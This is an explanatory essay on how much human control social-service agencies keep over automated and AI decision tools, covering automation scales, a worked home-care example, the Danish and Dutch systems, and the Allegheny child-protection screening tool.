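# How much human control to keep over AI decision tools in social services

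## Who decides what in social services, and what the tools do

Social services are the public agencies that pay benefits, protect children from abuse, arrange care for old and disabled people and help the unemployed back to work. Much of their work consists of making decisions about individual people. For most of the twentieth century a public employee made each decision from a paper file and a rule book. Since the 1960s agencies have used computers, first to print letters, later to do the arithmetic, and in some programmes to make the whole decision.

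The employee may be a social worker, a call screener on a child abuse hotline, a benefits officer or a care assessor. Caseworker is the common name for all of them. Researchers, judges and agencies disagree about how much say caseworkers should keep over the software's output, and the right answer may differ from one step of a case to the next.

### The decisions in a case

When a woman loses her job and claims income support, the agency starts with intake, where it receives her claim, a rental contract and some bank statements, and sorts the papers. It then screens cases to decide which need attention and how soon. Screening may be a formality for her claim, but for a call to a child abuse hotline it can be the most important decision, because it determines whether an investigator visits the family. The agency next decides whether she is eligible under the law and how much help she gets,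 which is a sum of money in her case and a number of weekly hours in home care. A fraud check may come before the first payment or years after the last one. If she misses an appointment, the agency can sanction her by cutting or stopping the benefit. She can then ask for an internal review, in which the agency reconsiders its own decision, and then appeal to a tribunal or a court.

Some of these steps need far more judgement than others. Once an agency knows a claimant's income, comparing it with a legal ceiling is arithmetic, but deciding whether she has looked hard enough for work takes judgement. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, pointed out in *AI and the future of social protection in OECD countries* (2025) that such conditions leave caseworkers room for interpretation, which also allows them to discriminate by race, religion or sex when they impose sanctions.

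The result of one step is also used in the next, often by a different agency. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how this works for Dutch child benefit. A municipality registers a birth and sends the record to the Social Insurance Bank, which pays the benefit. The bank then reports its decision to another body, whose computers start preparing a means-tested supplement. A mistake in the first record can affect every later step, and it is hard to undo. In the Dutch systems, staff could not delete the code for a decision that the agency had since withdrawn, and could only attach a note that it was wrong.

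### Three kinds of software

The oldest kind of tool runs on fixed rules. Programmers turn the law into a series of conditions, so the same facts always give the same answer. Dutch child benefit works this way. The bank's computer prepares an application from the birth record, the parents check it, and the computer then usually decides. In 2014 it decided 77% of cases. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had marked a case as a possible fraud risk or because the family had ties abroad and the database lacked the facts.

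Developers train a statistical model on records of past cases whose outcomes they already know. Training finds which facts went along with the outcome and how much weight to give each. For a new person, the model then produces a risk score, a number that estimates how likely the outcome is. The Danish Agency for Labour Market and Recruitment has a model that estimates whether a jobseeker will stay out of work for more than 26 weeks, using administrative records and an online survey about the person's behaviour. Jobseekers choose whether to take part. Those who do can see the full result, and the caseworker is free to ignore it.

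Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. Social services mostly use them to summarise and draft text. Camden Council in London has piloted a tool that summarises conversations with residents and carers, and suggests actions for the worker to consider.

People call all three "AI", and the official definitions do little to prevent this. European Union law defines an AI system by its capacity to "infer" outputs from inputs, so the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only executes rules written by people. But they include "expert systems", which draw conclusions from rules and facts that human experts have encoded. A benefits rule book turned into code could plausibly fall into either category. The guidelines also exclude some uses of logistic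 regression, a standard method for turning weighted facts into a probability. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that a regression used to judge benefit eligibility is clearly covered by the law.

The OECD uses a broader definition of AI. In Catalonia, the public consortium AOC built a tool that checks whether households in arrears qualify for protection from having their energy cut off. The tool only follows predefined rules, yet the OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* classes it as AI because it has an objective and infers a report from several inputs. In *The OECD's “Governing with Artificial Intelligence” report analyzes 200 real-world use cases*, AOC summarised a wider OECD review and noted that the most common cases used classic rules or machine learning, while language models were still rare. The Norwegian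 housing-aid system that Zouridis and colleagues liken to the Dutch systems also automated a legal decision completely, but the legal scholar Jon Bing remarked that nobody would want to call it artificial intelligence.

The AI label doesn't show who is in control. The Danish model learned its weights from data but leaves the caseworker's authority intact, while the Dutch child benefit system used fixed rules and made roughly three in four decisions without a caseworker. If anything, fixed rules make it easier to leave the person out, because a computer can act at once on a yes or a no, whereas a risk score is only a probability and somebody has to decide what should follow from it. This is presumably why AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a policy brief from a research project in eight European countries, recommends a public register that would include simple systems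 outside the EU's AI law.

### Discretion, and where software moves it

When software takes over a decision, it takes over a caseworker's discretion, which is the authority to choose among lawful outcomes in a case. In the classic account of discretion, *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers, social workers and welfare clerks make policy as well as carry it out, because their separate decisions add up to what the agency does. A legislature may promise a benefit, but the clerk who decides which claims look doubtful does much to determine who gets it.

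Lipsky gave several reasons why this power is hard to remove. Welfare regulations are so bulky, and change so often, that staff can apply them only selectively. Many situations are too complicated for instructions written in advance. The public wants impartial treatment but also compassion for special circumstances, and only a person on the spot can try to provide both. But he also recognised that caseworkers have too many clients and too little time, so they develop shortcuts, which at worst turn into favouritism and stereotyping.

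In one of his examples, the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its projects racially, adopted a rule in 1968 that applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Many employees disliked the rule, particularly on behalf of the elderly white tenants they had traditionally favoured. They told preferred applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Files went missing, and project managers did not report empty flats or showed unwanted applicants only the worst ones. The plan did not work. These employees used their discretion to act on a prejudice, though staff in other offices use it to protect families whose circumstances the rules did not foresee.

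Lipsky thought Americans were "not prepared as a society to abandon decisions about people" to machines, but one Dutch agency had already gone some way towards doing so. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the agency awarded student grants. At first, officials knew many of their students and had enormous leeway. They gave women less than men on the theory that women could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s to store information and print decisions, but automating one step forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s officers could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. A new law in 1986 set out the assessment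 in minute detail. From then on staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person considered an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. Ten years later students had begun to enter the data themselves, and the typists' jobs were disappearing too.

Bovens and Zouridis called these stages the street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. They mainly argue that discretion moves to the people who design the system rather than disappearing. Statutes contain vague terms, and whoever writes the code has to give each term one exact meaning. In the student grants case, the designers chose a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. When a designer misreads a rule, the error affects every student in the country at once, instead of only the cases one officer handles. A correction to the system also reaches every student at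 once.

Automation had benefits. A computer could not be influenced by seeing who came by car, and research that Bovens and Zouridis cited found better legal quality in decisions where expert systems gave full support. They also limited their argument to large "decision factories" that apply if/then laws, which specify what an agency must do when certain facts hold. A law that requires a social worker to weigh a child's interests is much harder to program, and neither the 2002 article nor its 2020 sequel claims that social work has changed in the same way.

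Zouridis and colleagues later reported Dutch research in which front-line staff kept some freedom that managers could no longer see, and noted that staff can still steer a result through how they enter the facts. But they also found that software increasingly selects which cases reach a person, so even the remaining human decisions start from a selection that no caseworker made. Discretion had moved to the designers, but in the two systems van Eck had studied, the decision rules had grown over so many years that IT experts could not separate them from the rest of the administrative process. As a result, nobody could easily say what the designers had decided.

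### Two kinds of error

An agency can wrongly refuse help to somebody with a right to it, or investigate a family that has done nothing wrong. It can also make the opposite mistakes by paying somebody with no right to the money or missing a child in danger. Statisticians speak of false positives and false negatives, but these terms are confusing in this field because they refer to opposite mistakes depending on whether a tool is used to find eligible people or fraudsters.

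A wrongful refusal or investigation immediately harms the claimant or the family, who often have no savings to carry them through an appeal. In the Netherlands, the tax authorities falsely accused nearly 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019. Many fell into debt, some lost their homes, and the state took more than 1,000 children into custody as a result. Other eligible people go without help and leave no record, because they give up before there is a decision to appeal. Before Catalonia automated its energy checks, more than half of eligible households were missing out, by one estimate, because the procedure was so burdensome.

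Taxpayers each lose very little when an agency makes a wrongful payment, but a claimant who has spent the money in good faith suffers when the agency demands it back. If social services miss a danger to a child, it is the child who may be harmed.

For any given risk score, lowering the cut-off for flagging a case means missing fewer children in danger but investigating more families needlessly. In an invented example, a hotline receives 1,000 reports, 50 of which concern a child in real danger. With a high cut-off, the score might flag 40 of those 50 along with 100 harmless cases, leaving ten children unprotected and 100 families facing a needless investigation. A lower cut-off might catch 46 of the 50 but flag 250 harmless cases. More data cannot determine how many needless investigations are justified to protect one child.

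A better tool can improve the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. The OECD cites British research on repeat domestic violence in which a machine learning model wrongly cleared 6.3% of cases, against 11.5% for the traditional screening tool. The researchers still had to assume that detecting too much is better than detecting too little. Whether that assumption holds depends on what happens after a case is flagged. Moving a call up the queue does very little harm to a wrongly flagged household, but removing a child does a great deal. Someone has to choose the cut-off for flagging a case, and a designer who chooses it is exercising the kind of discretion that Bovens and Zouridis described.

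### How widely agencies use the tools, and why

The newest international figures cover government as a whole. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 27 of 36 member countries used AI in public services, up from 22 of 33 in the previous survey two years earlier. The number using it for internal processes rose from 23 of 33 to 31 of 36. Some 64% of countries used generative AI, which includes language models, for at least one purpose, most often to help public servants draft, search and summarise. Germany and the United States did not take part. The answers describe 2023 and 2024, so use at the end of 2026 is very likely higher.

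Figures for social services alone are patchier:

- About half of the public employment services in OECD countries use AI, most often to match jobseekers with vacancies.
- A European observatory had listed 58 uses by national governments in social protection by May 2025, plus 40 local and 17 regional ones.
- Chatbots, paperwork and fraud detection account for most current use in social protection, and prediction is less common.

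All these counts probably understate how much software decides, because they include only what governments call AI. Adams, in *Leveraging technology and data advances to improve social programme coverage*, a 2024 OECD chapter, found that other statistical methods were still more common than AI in automated decisions. Norway and Slovakia, for example, pay a benefit when a child is born without the parents having to apply, which needs only a birth register and a rule. A count of countries also doesn't show how many decisions a tool is used in, or whether a caseworker can change the result.

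Agencies give fairly consistent reasons for adopting the tools, most often to save staff time. Kela, the Finnish social insurance institution, estimates that automatically sorting more than 16 million attachments in 2024 saved 38 person-years of work. The German Federal Employment Agency says its tool for classifying job adverts cut the time per advert, previously more than ten minutes, by over 60%. Agencies also want to apply rules more consistently. Catalan municipalities had been applying the energy law in different ways, and the shared tool gave them one set of criteria. Agencies also hope to reach people who never claim, and to catch fraud and error.

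The Finnish and German savings come from sorting documents, where a mistake does little harm and a person still makes the important decision. We can learn little from them about what happens when software screens a family or stops a benefit. Governments have done little to find out. Half of the countries in the OECD survey said that evidence of potential efficiency or savings informs their decisions to adopt AI, but only 10 of 36 reported measuring the impact of any AI use.

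## The degrees of automation, from advice to full automation

The degree of automation is how much of a decision the software makes before a person can change the result. Most tools in social services fall between the Danish jobseeker model, which a caseworker can ignore, and the Dutch child benefit system, which usually makes decisions without a person. Engineers began rating automation on a scale almost fifty years ago.

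### Ten levels for undersea vehicles

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan later explained that people at the time thought of a system as either automated or not, and that he and Verplank proposed their levels to counter this idea. The scale runs as follows:

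1. The person does the whole job, and the computer at most carries out finished instructions.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and announces it early enough for the person to stop it.
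7. The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and itself determines whether to report.
10. The computer also determines whether to do the job at all.

If the person does nothing, the system takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. This is probably the most important step on the scale for a benefits office, because overworked staff leave many things undone. From level 7 upwards, the person can no longer stop the action in time, and the levels differ mainly in how much she learns about it.

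Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, applies a shorter, five-level scale by Simmler and Frischknecht to government. The machine offers options, acts on approval, acts unless a person vetoes, acts and then informs, or acts without telling anyone. His example of a veto is an email spam filter, but the filter moves a message before the user looks for it, so the user can undo the action but can't prevent it. If a benefit payment is stopped this way on Monday and resumes on Friday, the claimant may miss a rent payment.

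Simmler and Frischknecht rate automation separately from autonomy, which is a system's capacity to decide and learn independently. The Dutch child benefit system would score high on automation and very low on autonomy, since programmers wrote all the rules.

An agency can't use these levels alone to decide which one to choose. Critics complained about this, and Sheridan answered that the 1978 report was never meant to guide design. The levels don't predict performance well either. In a reply to a fellow researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often differ from what researchers observe in real workplaces. A level describes what the person and the machine are allowed to do, so researchers still have to measure how well they do it.

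### Rating each function separately

A single level of automation also combines different kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore rates automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. A home-care system might fetch medical records and calculate a score for the applicant's needs, leave the number of hours to the caseworker, and then send the letter and book the carers. It would rate high on gathering, analysing and acting but low on choosing, a difference that an average of the four ratings would hide.

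In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024), Irons, Cooper and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed research on which functions to automate. They found that automating the choice of what to do tends to bring fewer benefits and more problems than automating the gathering and analysis of information or the final action. One reason is that people who take no part in choosing lose track of the situation, so they may be unable to correct the system when it fails. The finding is a reasonable starting point for a welfare office, but it does not come from studies of welfare offices. The review drew on human factors and computer science, and the group tried out its criteria on scientific tasks such as genome annotation.

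### In, on and out of the loop

Three newer labels are more common in policy debates. A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot act without her, "on the loop" if it acts by itself while she watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if she cannot intervene. *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (Engin, 2025) cites a 2012 report by Bonnie Docherty for these labels. The report was about autonomous weapons, where an operator might watch a single machine and stop it before it fires. A benefits system may issue thousands of letters overnight with nobody watching each one, so "on the loop" would usually mean that a manager reviews statistics or a sample of cases after the letters have gone out.

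"In the loop" is even less informative. It can describe a caseworker who visits an applicant and sets her hours of care, a colleague who clicks to confirm 80 results a day, and an assessor who types answers into a tool and must apply its result. Only the first has much control over the decision. To understand an arrangement, we also need to know which steps and cases a person sees and what she can change.

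### A ladder for social services

A scale with six levels suits social services better. Mrs Novak, an invented applicant, is 81, lives alone and has recently had a fall. Software uses a questionnaire and her records to calculate that she needs nine hours of home care a week. But her daughter, who cooks for her every evening, is moving abroad next month, and the questionnaire covers only the help Mrs Novak has now. Anyone who knew about the move would give her about thirteen hours.

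| Rung | If no caseworker steps in | How Mrs Novak can get thirteen hours |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory tool | There is no decision, only a suggestion of nine hours | The caseworker writes thirteen and need not say why |
| Default with override | The nine hours take effect after five days | The caseworker changes the figure within five days and writes a reason |
| A person confirming each result | Mrs Novak waits | The caseworker refuses to confirm and sends the case back for a new assessment |
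| Triage | The nine hours take effect at once if the software classes the case as simple; otherwise Mrs Novak waits | A caseworker sets thirteen hours if the software passes her the case; otherwise Mrs Novak must ask for a review |
| Binding tool | Mrs Novak waits until a caseworker enters her answers | The caseworker can correct a wrong answer but not the result, so Mrs Novak must ask for a review |
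| Fully automated decision | The nine hours take effect at once | Mrs Novak must notice the problem herself and ask for a review, which may take months |

With an advisory tool, the caseworker does no more work to disagree than to agree. The agency still has to choose when to show her the tool's estimate. Van Rooy warns that people who receive a set of options may favour the first one they see, a bias called anchoring. If the caseworker reads "nine hours" before she visits, thirteen may seem excessive. The agency could avoid this by hiding the estimate until she has recorded her own.

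Under a default with override, which errors get corrected depends largely on how hard the designers make it to disagree. Suppose that accepting the nine hours takes ten seconds, while changing them takes half an hour of form-filling and a manager's signature. A caseworker who is sure that Mrs Novak needs thirteen hours will probably make the change, but one who thinks ten might be fairer will probably leave it at nine. The office then corrects large errors but leaves small ones. Designers can also cap the change at, say, two hours either way, which would prevent any caseworker from giving Mrs Novak the thirteen hours she needs. The written reasons discourage frivolous changes and can also help designers improve the tool. If twenty of them mention a relative who is about to leave, the designers know which question to add.

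If the caseworker is ill for all five days before the deadline, the letter goes out without anyone looking at the case, and Mrs Novak in effect receives a fully automated decision.

Requiring a person to confirm each result removes this danger, because no letter can go out without her approval. Sheridan and Verplank therefore put approval below veto on their scale. On this ladder, confirmation ranks higher than a default because the person usually gets involved later. With a default, the caseworker still handles the case and may have met Mrs Novak. When a person only confirms results, the software has already collected the records, calculated the hours and drafted the letter before she opens the file. She would learn about the daughter only if she made a phone call. In an agency where the person confirming has also visited the applicant, the two rungs could reasonably swap places.

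The caseworker may also be unable to enter her own figure, much like the Dutch student grant officers of the early 1980s. If the caseworker rejects the nine hours of help, Mrs Novak gets none while the case is processed again. So even a conscientious caseworker might confirm a figure she thinks is too low.

In triage, caseworkers keep control over some cases and have none over the rest, so what happens to Mrs Novak depends largely on the sorting rule. If the rule sends everyone with a recent fall to a caseworker, she gets a visit. If it selects only incomplete questionnaires and awards above ten hours, her letter goes out the same night without review. The software can't flag her case on the basis of her daughter's move, because it has no record of it. Triage therefore works best when a case's difficulty shows up in the data. The number of difficult cases it misses depends on how common they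 are and how well the rule finds them.

A binding tool can involve a caseworker in every case and still leave her less control than triage does. She may spend two hours with Mrs Novak, hear about the daughter and have no say over the nine hours. Australia's care assessment tool works this way. The caseworker can influence the result only through the answers she enters. If she has to record whether Mrs Novak can prepare a meal, and Mrs Novak can on good days, she has some room to choose.

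With full automation, all the effort falls on the applicant. Mrs Novak has to realise that nine hours will be too few, find out that she can object, and manage on nine hours in the meantime. Staff can still change the rule for future applicants, but that won't help her unless they also reopen old cases.

### How partly supervised systems divide the work

Triage is one form of a partly supervised (some writers say "semi-supervised") system, in which software decides some cases or steps and leaves the rest to people. Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, studied four areas of Danish administration where people and software share decisions. In three of them (illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation), software made 70–80% of the decisions without a public servant. When a case required discretion or lacked essential data, the system passed it to an employee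 and suggested what to do. The system resumed processing the case once the employee had finished.

The Danish illness benefit system divides work by case and by step. An employee may work on a difficult case without carrying it through to the end, so reading a figure such as "20–30% handled by people" as the share of cases that employees decide alone would overstate their role. The authorities were still introducing the illness benefit and property systems when Roehl and Crompvoets described them, so the shares may have changed since.

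In the fourth area, helping people back to work after a long illness, employees handled all of the roughly 120,000 decisions a year. The agency divided the work only by step. Software compiled the data and suggested the next procedural step, while employees talked to people to judge whether they could work again.

An agency can also let software grant applications in full but require a caseworker for any refusal or reduction. If Mrs Novak had asked for thirteen hours, the software could have granted all thirteen at once, but it would have had to pass a proposal of nine to a caseworker. This protects applicants against wrongful refusals but lets errors in their favour through unchecked. Applicants whose claims look weak also wait longer. The US Social Security Administration uses a milder version in its Quick Disability Determinations, where a model picks out disability claims that are likely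 to succeed so that staff can process them sooner. The system is one of four federal cases in *Exploring the Complexity of AI Applications in the Public Sector* (Huang, Gil-Garcia and Gascó-Hernández, 2024).

Irons and colleagues list further ways to share a large workload. A person can set rules in advance for different kinds of case, or decide on a whole batch at once. They point out that in all of these, the system handles some cases without human intervention. A manager who approves 500 care renewals with one signature has formally confirmed each of them, but she may not have read any.

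The word "semi-supervised" causes confusion because it has an older, unrelated meaning in machine learning, where it describes how developers train a model. In supervised learning, every training record has a label, which gives the right answer. In unsupervised learning, no record has a label, and the program looks for patterns. Semi-supervised learning uses partly labelled data, for instance 2,000 old care applications that experts have scored and 50,000 that are unscored.

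How a system is built or trained does not determine who checks its results later. The Danish property valuation system uses supervised machine learning but makes most of its decisions without human supervision. An agency could also train a model on partly labelled data and use it only for advice, or build a triage system from fixed rules with no training at all.

### Formal and real control

The rungs describe the formal degree of automation, meaning what the rules and the software allow each person to do. The real degree depends on what people do in practice. If caseworkers can override the tool but never do, the decisions are in effect fully automated. A year without overrides doesn't prove that this has happened, because the tool may have been right every time. To find out, reviewers can check whether anybody changed the result in cases where the tool was wrong, such as Mrs Novak's.

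Workload alone can make human review weaker in practice than it is on paper. A caseworker who has to confirm 84 results in a seven-hour day has five minutes for each. That is long enough to spot a missing signature but not to phone a client and ask who cooks her dinner. Review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority, information, competence and time to change the result. An agency can grant authority by writing a rule, but it has to spend money to provide the information, competence and time.

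Published ratings often reflect only the formal degree of automation. Huang and colleagues, for example, rate predictive policing as low in autonomy because police officers usually have to examine and approve the results. We can't tell how much control the officers have without knowing how often they reject results and whether they reject the right ones. Engin, citing research by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, argues that nominal oversight often fails to produce real accountability. Records of caseworkers' overrides allow a more direct test of this.

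The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described a related problem in industrial plants. Designers may regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, yet still expect them to take over when conditions become abnormal. Similarly, an agency that automates routine care applications leaves its caseworkers the hardest cases while giving them fewer ordinary ones to learn from. Irons and colleagues advise against full automation where workers need to keep the skill to do the task by hand.

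Real control can also exceed formal control. A caseworker with a binding tool may learn which answers produce thirteen hours, much as the Dutch staff can steer a result through the facts they enter. She might do it for Mrs Novak, whose need is real, or for applicants she happens to like, as the Boston housing staff did. Her managers would struggle to tell which, because the record shows only that she filled in a form and applied the result.

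### Do fixed rungs still fit?

Engin argues that discrete categories no longer describe how people and AI systems work together. She says authority shifts gradually as systems become more capable and people come to trust them. Diagnostic software in hospitals, for instance, has moved from flagging anomalies towards making preliminary diagnoses. Some newer systems can also change the division of labour while they run, and may hand a case back when it goes beyond their tested abilities. She proposes placing systems along three continuous dimensions: who has authority to decide, how independently the process runs and who is accountable.

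A tool's degree of automation can change without anyone announcing it. For example, a home-care tool may only give advice at first, until an update enters its figure in the decision form and makes it the default. If the agency rated the tool only when it bought it, that rating would now be wrong. The agency should rate the tool again after every update and whenever staff start to use it differently.

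The rungs are still useful when change is gradual, because they mark points where the rules for governing a system need to change. Engin herself adds such thresholds to her continuous dimensions. Mrs Novak's letter either can or can't go out before someone has examined her case, however gradually the agency reached that point. A system that decides as it works which cases to hand back is doing triage, and each case still takes one route or another.

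The same approach works for AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. An agent might predict how Mrs Novak's health will change, recommend a number of hours of care, decide on that number and book the carers. An agency can set the degree of human control for each step, much as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed for simpler machines.

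The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) objects instead to the idea of a single line from human control to automation, because a system can have a lot of both. Software could collect all of Mrs Novak's records, calculate her hours for several possible futures and draft the letter, while the caseworker could still change any figure. On the ladder this is an advisory tool, a label that understates how much the software does. The rung shows who controls the decision, so an agency needs to describe separately how much of the other work the software does.

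Language models are harder to place on this scale. As Engin points out, people can keep the authority to decide and still depend for their information on a process they can't inspect. If a model summarises a conversation with Mrs Novak and leaves out her daughter's move, the caseworker can still choose any number of hours but will probably choose the wrong one. Rating the summary's degree of automation separately from the decision's draws attention to this risk, but it can't measure how much the summary influenced the caseworker.

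Irons and colleagues use "collaboration" to mean a sustained exchange in which each round builds on the one before. After a caseworker and a language model have revised Mrs Novak's assessment four times, there may be no separate machine result to override, and it may be impossible to tell from the final text whether the caseworker or the model left out the daughter.

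## The view that tools should advise and caseworkers decide

Many people in social work think that when a decision could change a client's life, software should only advise. Perron, Goldkind and colleagues (2025), in *Human services organizations and the responsible integration of AI*, say a human should always remain "the active, ethical agent in practice decisions". They teach at American schools of social work. They do use language models themselves to sort case notes, and recommend them for searching an agency's policies.

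Practitioners can be stricter. For *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (2024), Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues interviewed 13 British social work professionals, none of whom wanted AI even to support high-stakes decisions. One spoke of "how horrible it can feel" to think that a machine is deciding about you. The British Association of Social Workers helped recruit the interviewees, but they gave their own views, not the association's. They had accepted a personal invitation or answered an advert, so they may hold stronger opinions than their colleagues.

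Public agencies that use risk scores in child protection usually present them as aids to a human decision. The Associated Press's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) cites an American Civil Liberties Union count that at least 26 states had considered such tools and at least 11 had deployed them. Erin Dalton, who directs the Department of Human Services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, told the news agency that her county would never use its tool on its own and that she doubted any county would. Her department's Allegheny Family Screening Tool was the first of its kind, and researchers have studied it closely.

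### What the Allegheny tool predicts

State law requires Allegheny County to investigate every hotline report of physical or sexual abuse, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). The county may investigate or dismiss other reports, such as those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The tool's score plays a part only in decisions about these other reports, which make up about 82% of the total.

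The call screener reads the allegations and the family's history, and then runs the tool. For each child in the household, the tool estimates how likely a court is to order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers a twentieth of the children in the developers' data, so a child who scores 20 has an estimated risk in the top 5%. The screener sees only the highest score in the household.

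*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) lists the records used in the tool's second version: child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, mental health and addiction services, and births. The model also uses the allegations. The developers' statistical method kept 126 of 451 candidate variables. The developers left out data on welfare benefits and food stamps, which the first version had used, because those data had changed over time. Race is not among the variables.

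### Facts missing from the records

The most common argument for leaving the decision to a caseworker is that she knows things the software doesn't. This is true almost by design in Allegheny. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) explain in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the tool uses only information the screener could look up herself, though she may not have time to read it all or know how to weigh it. She also has the details of the call. The second version of the tool is wrong often enough that such knowledge could help. Given one child whom a court later removed and one whom it didn't, the model ranks the removed child higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

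One of the British interviewees said an assessment draws on things like "the feel of when you go into a house". Another pointed out that in the Bangladeshi community, handing a relative's care to outsiders often counts as a family failure, which a good care assessor takes into account. These arguments apply better to home visits than to hotlines, since a call screener never enters the house.

Risk questionnaires lose information about families. Saxena and Sage (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, studied one that more than 30 American states have adopted. They found that its scores did not match the risks that caseworkers who used it described in their notes. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) reports that models trained on such questionnaires predicted poorly, and argues that fixed categories oversimplify complicated cases. Neither result shows that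 the notes were right, since a caseworker can misjudge a family in notes as easily as on a form.

The same doubt applies to what caseworkers say when they disagree with a score. Wildeman's *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When their own decision differed from the score, they explained that the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their minds. Sometimes they were surely right. But no tool will ever have all the information about a family, so caseworkers can give this explanation in every case, including those where they are wrong.

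Critics of the advisory view add that caseworkers disagree with each other. Allegheny County DHS says that before it adopted the tool, its screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. But the model assigns these risk levels, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been good judgement. For example, a screener might have dismissed a high-scoring report because the caller was plainly trying to get back at an ex-husband.

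The evidence of racial bias is harder to dismiss. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that before the county adopted the tool, it was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. Among reports with the same risk score and similar allegations, the gap was still about 6 points. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool, so they have an interest in showing that screeners need it.

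Defenders of advisory tools can answer, as Dalton does, that the score gives a biased screener a second opinion. However, a screener who is allowed to ignore the score without giving a reason can ignore it out of prejudice, and her manager will have no record of why.

### The prediction and the legal test

Child protection agencies have to respond when they have good reason to suspect that a child is in "present or impending danger", as *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) puts it, but the Allegheny model predicts removal within two years. If a neighbour reports a toddler alone in a flat tonight, and the parents have never dealt with a public agency, the child may be in danger and still get a low score. A teenager who has missed some school may get a high score because of his parents' history. Someone has to interpret the prediction to answer the legal question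 of whether the agency must respond. The prediction is closer to the legal question for neglect in Pennsylvania, where these reports concern a risk of harm, but the two still differ.

Removal is also a decision that officials make, so if they have removed poor children too readily in the past, the model's predictions will repeat that pattern. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept this concern as valid, and they checked the scores against hospital records. Children with a high-risk report had 1.73 times the odds of a hospital visit for an injury, and 1.46 times the odds of a visit for an injury from abuse. They also compared cancer visits, because abuse does not cause cancer, and found no clear link among children overall. But among children who were not Black, those with a high-risk report had 1.68 times the odds of a cancer visit, a statistically significant difference. The score seems to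 reflect real danger along with something else, perhaps how much contact a family has with public services and hospitals.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports the related objection that a record in a public programme is often a sign of poverty. A family that pays for private therapy leaves no record in the county's data. Bruce Noel, who oversees the call screeners, told the Associated Press that his office knows the population it serves will get higher scores than white middle-class families.

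A screener who understands this can discount a score that mostly reflects poverty, but many could not because they didn't know what went into it. DHS cites interviews by Kawakami and colleagues (2022) in which screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different facts to figure out how it worked.

Still, the screeners' judgement has helped correct the tool. The first version also predicted whether somebody would report the same family again, so parents in a custody dispute could score high because of repeated calls. Staff found that these high scores often did not match the cases they thought worth investigating, and the developers dropped that prediction.

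### Whether stepping in would help

A high risk does not by itself justify an investigation, because the investigation may change nothing. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments* distinguishes the riskiest cases from the most responsive ones, where action makes the most difference. Suppose a child in one family has a 40% risk of serious harm, which an investigation and the services that follow would reduce to 38%. In a second family, the same steps would reduce the risk from 20% to 5%. If an agency with one free investigator went by risk, it would send her to the first family, but she would do far more good at the second.

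The Allegheny score can't show this difference because its developers trained the model only on reports that the county had investigated. It estimates what happens after an investigation, with no data on what happens without one. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) cites a review which found that such tools used a family's cooperation with caseworkers to predict the risk of maltreatment, but did not assess whether the agency's interventions worked.

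A caseworker can at least ask whether help would work, but a call screener may not know the answer. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Allegheny's screeners did not find out what happened to the families they had referred or dismissed, except in very rare cases where a child died or nearly died. So they had little chance to learn which investigations do any good, and hearing only about the worst mistakes probably encourages them to investigate too much. DHS has said it plans to give screeners tailored feedback on their overrides.

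### Someone to answer to the family

If a caseworker decides, the parents can ask her why, and her supervisor or a judge can hold her to her answer. Allegheny County relies on this argument when it says that its workers are ultimately responsible for who is investigated.

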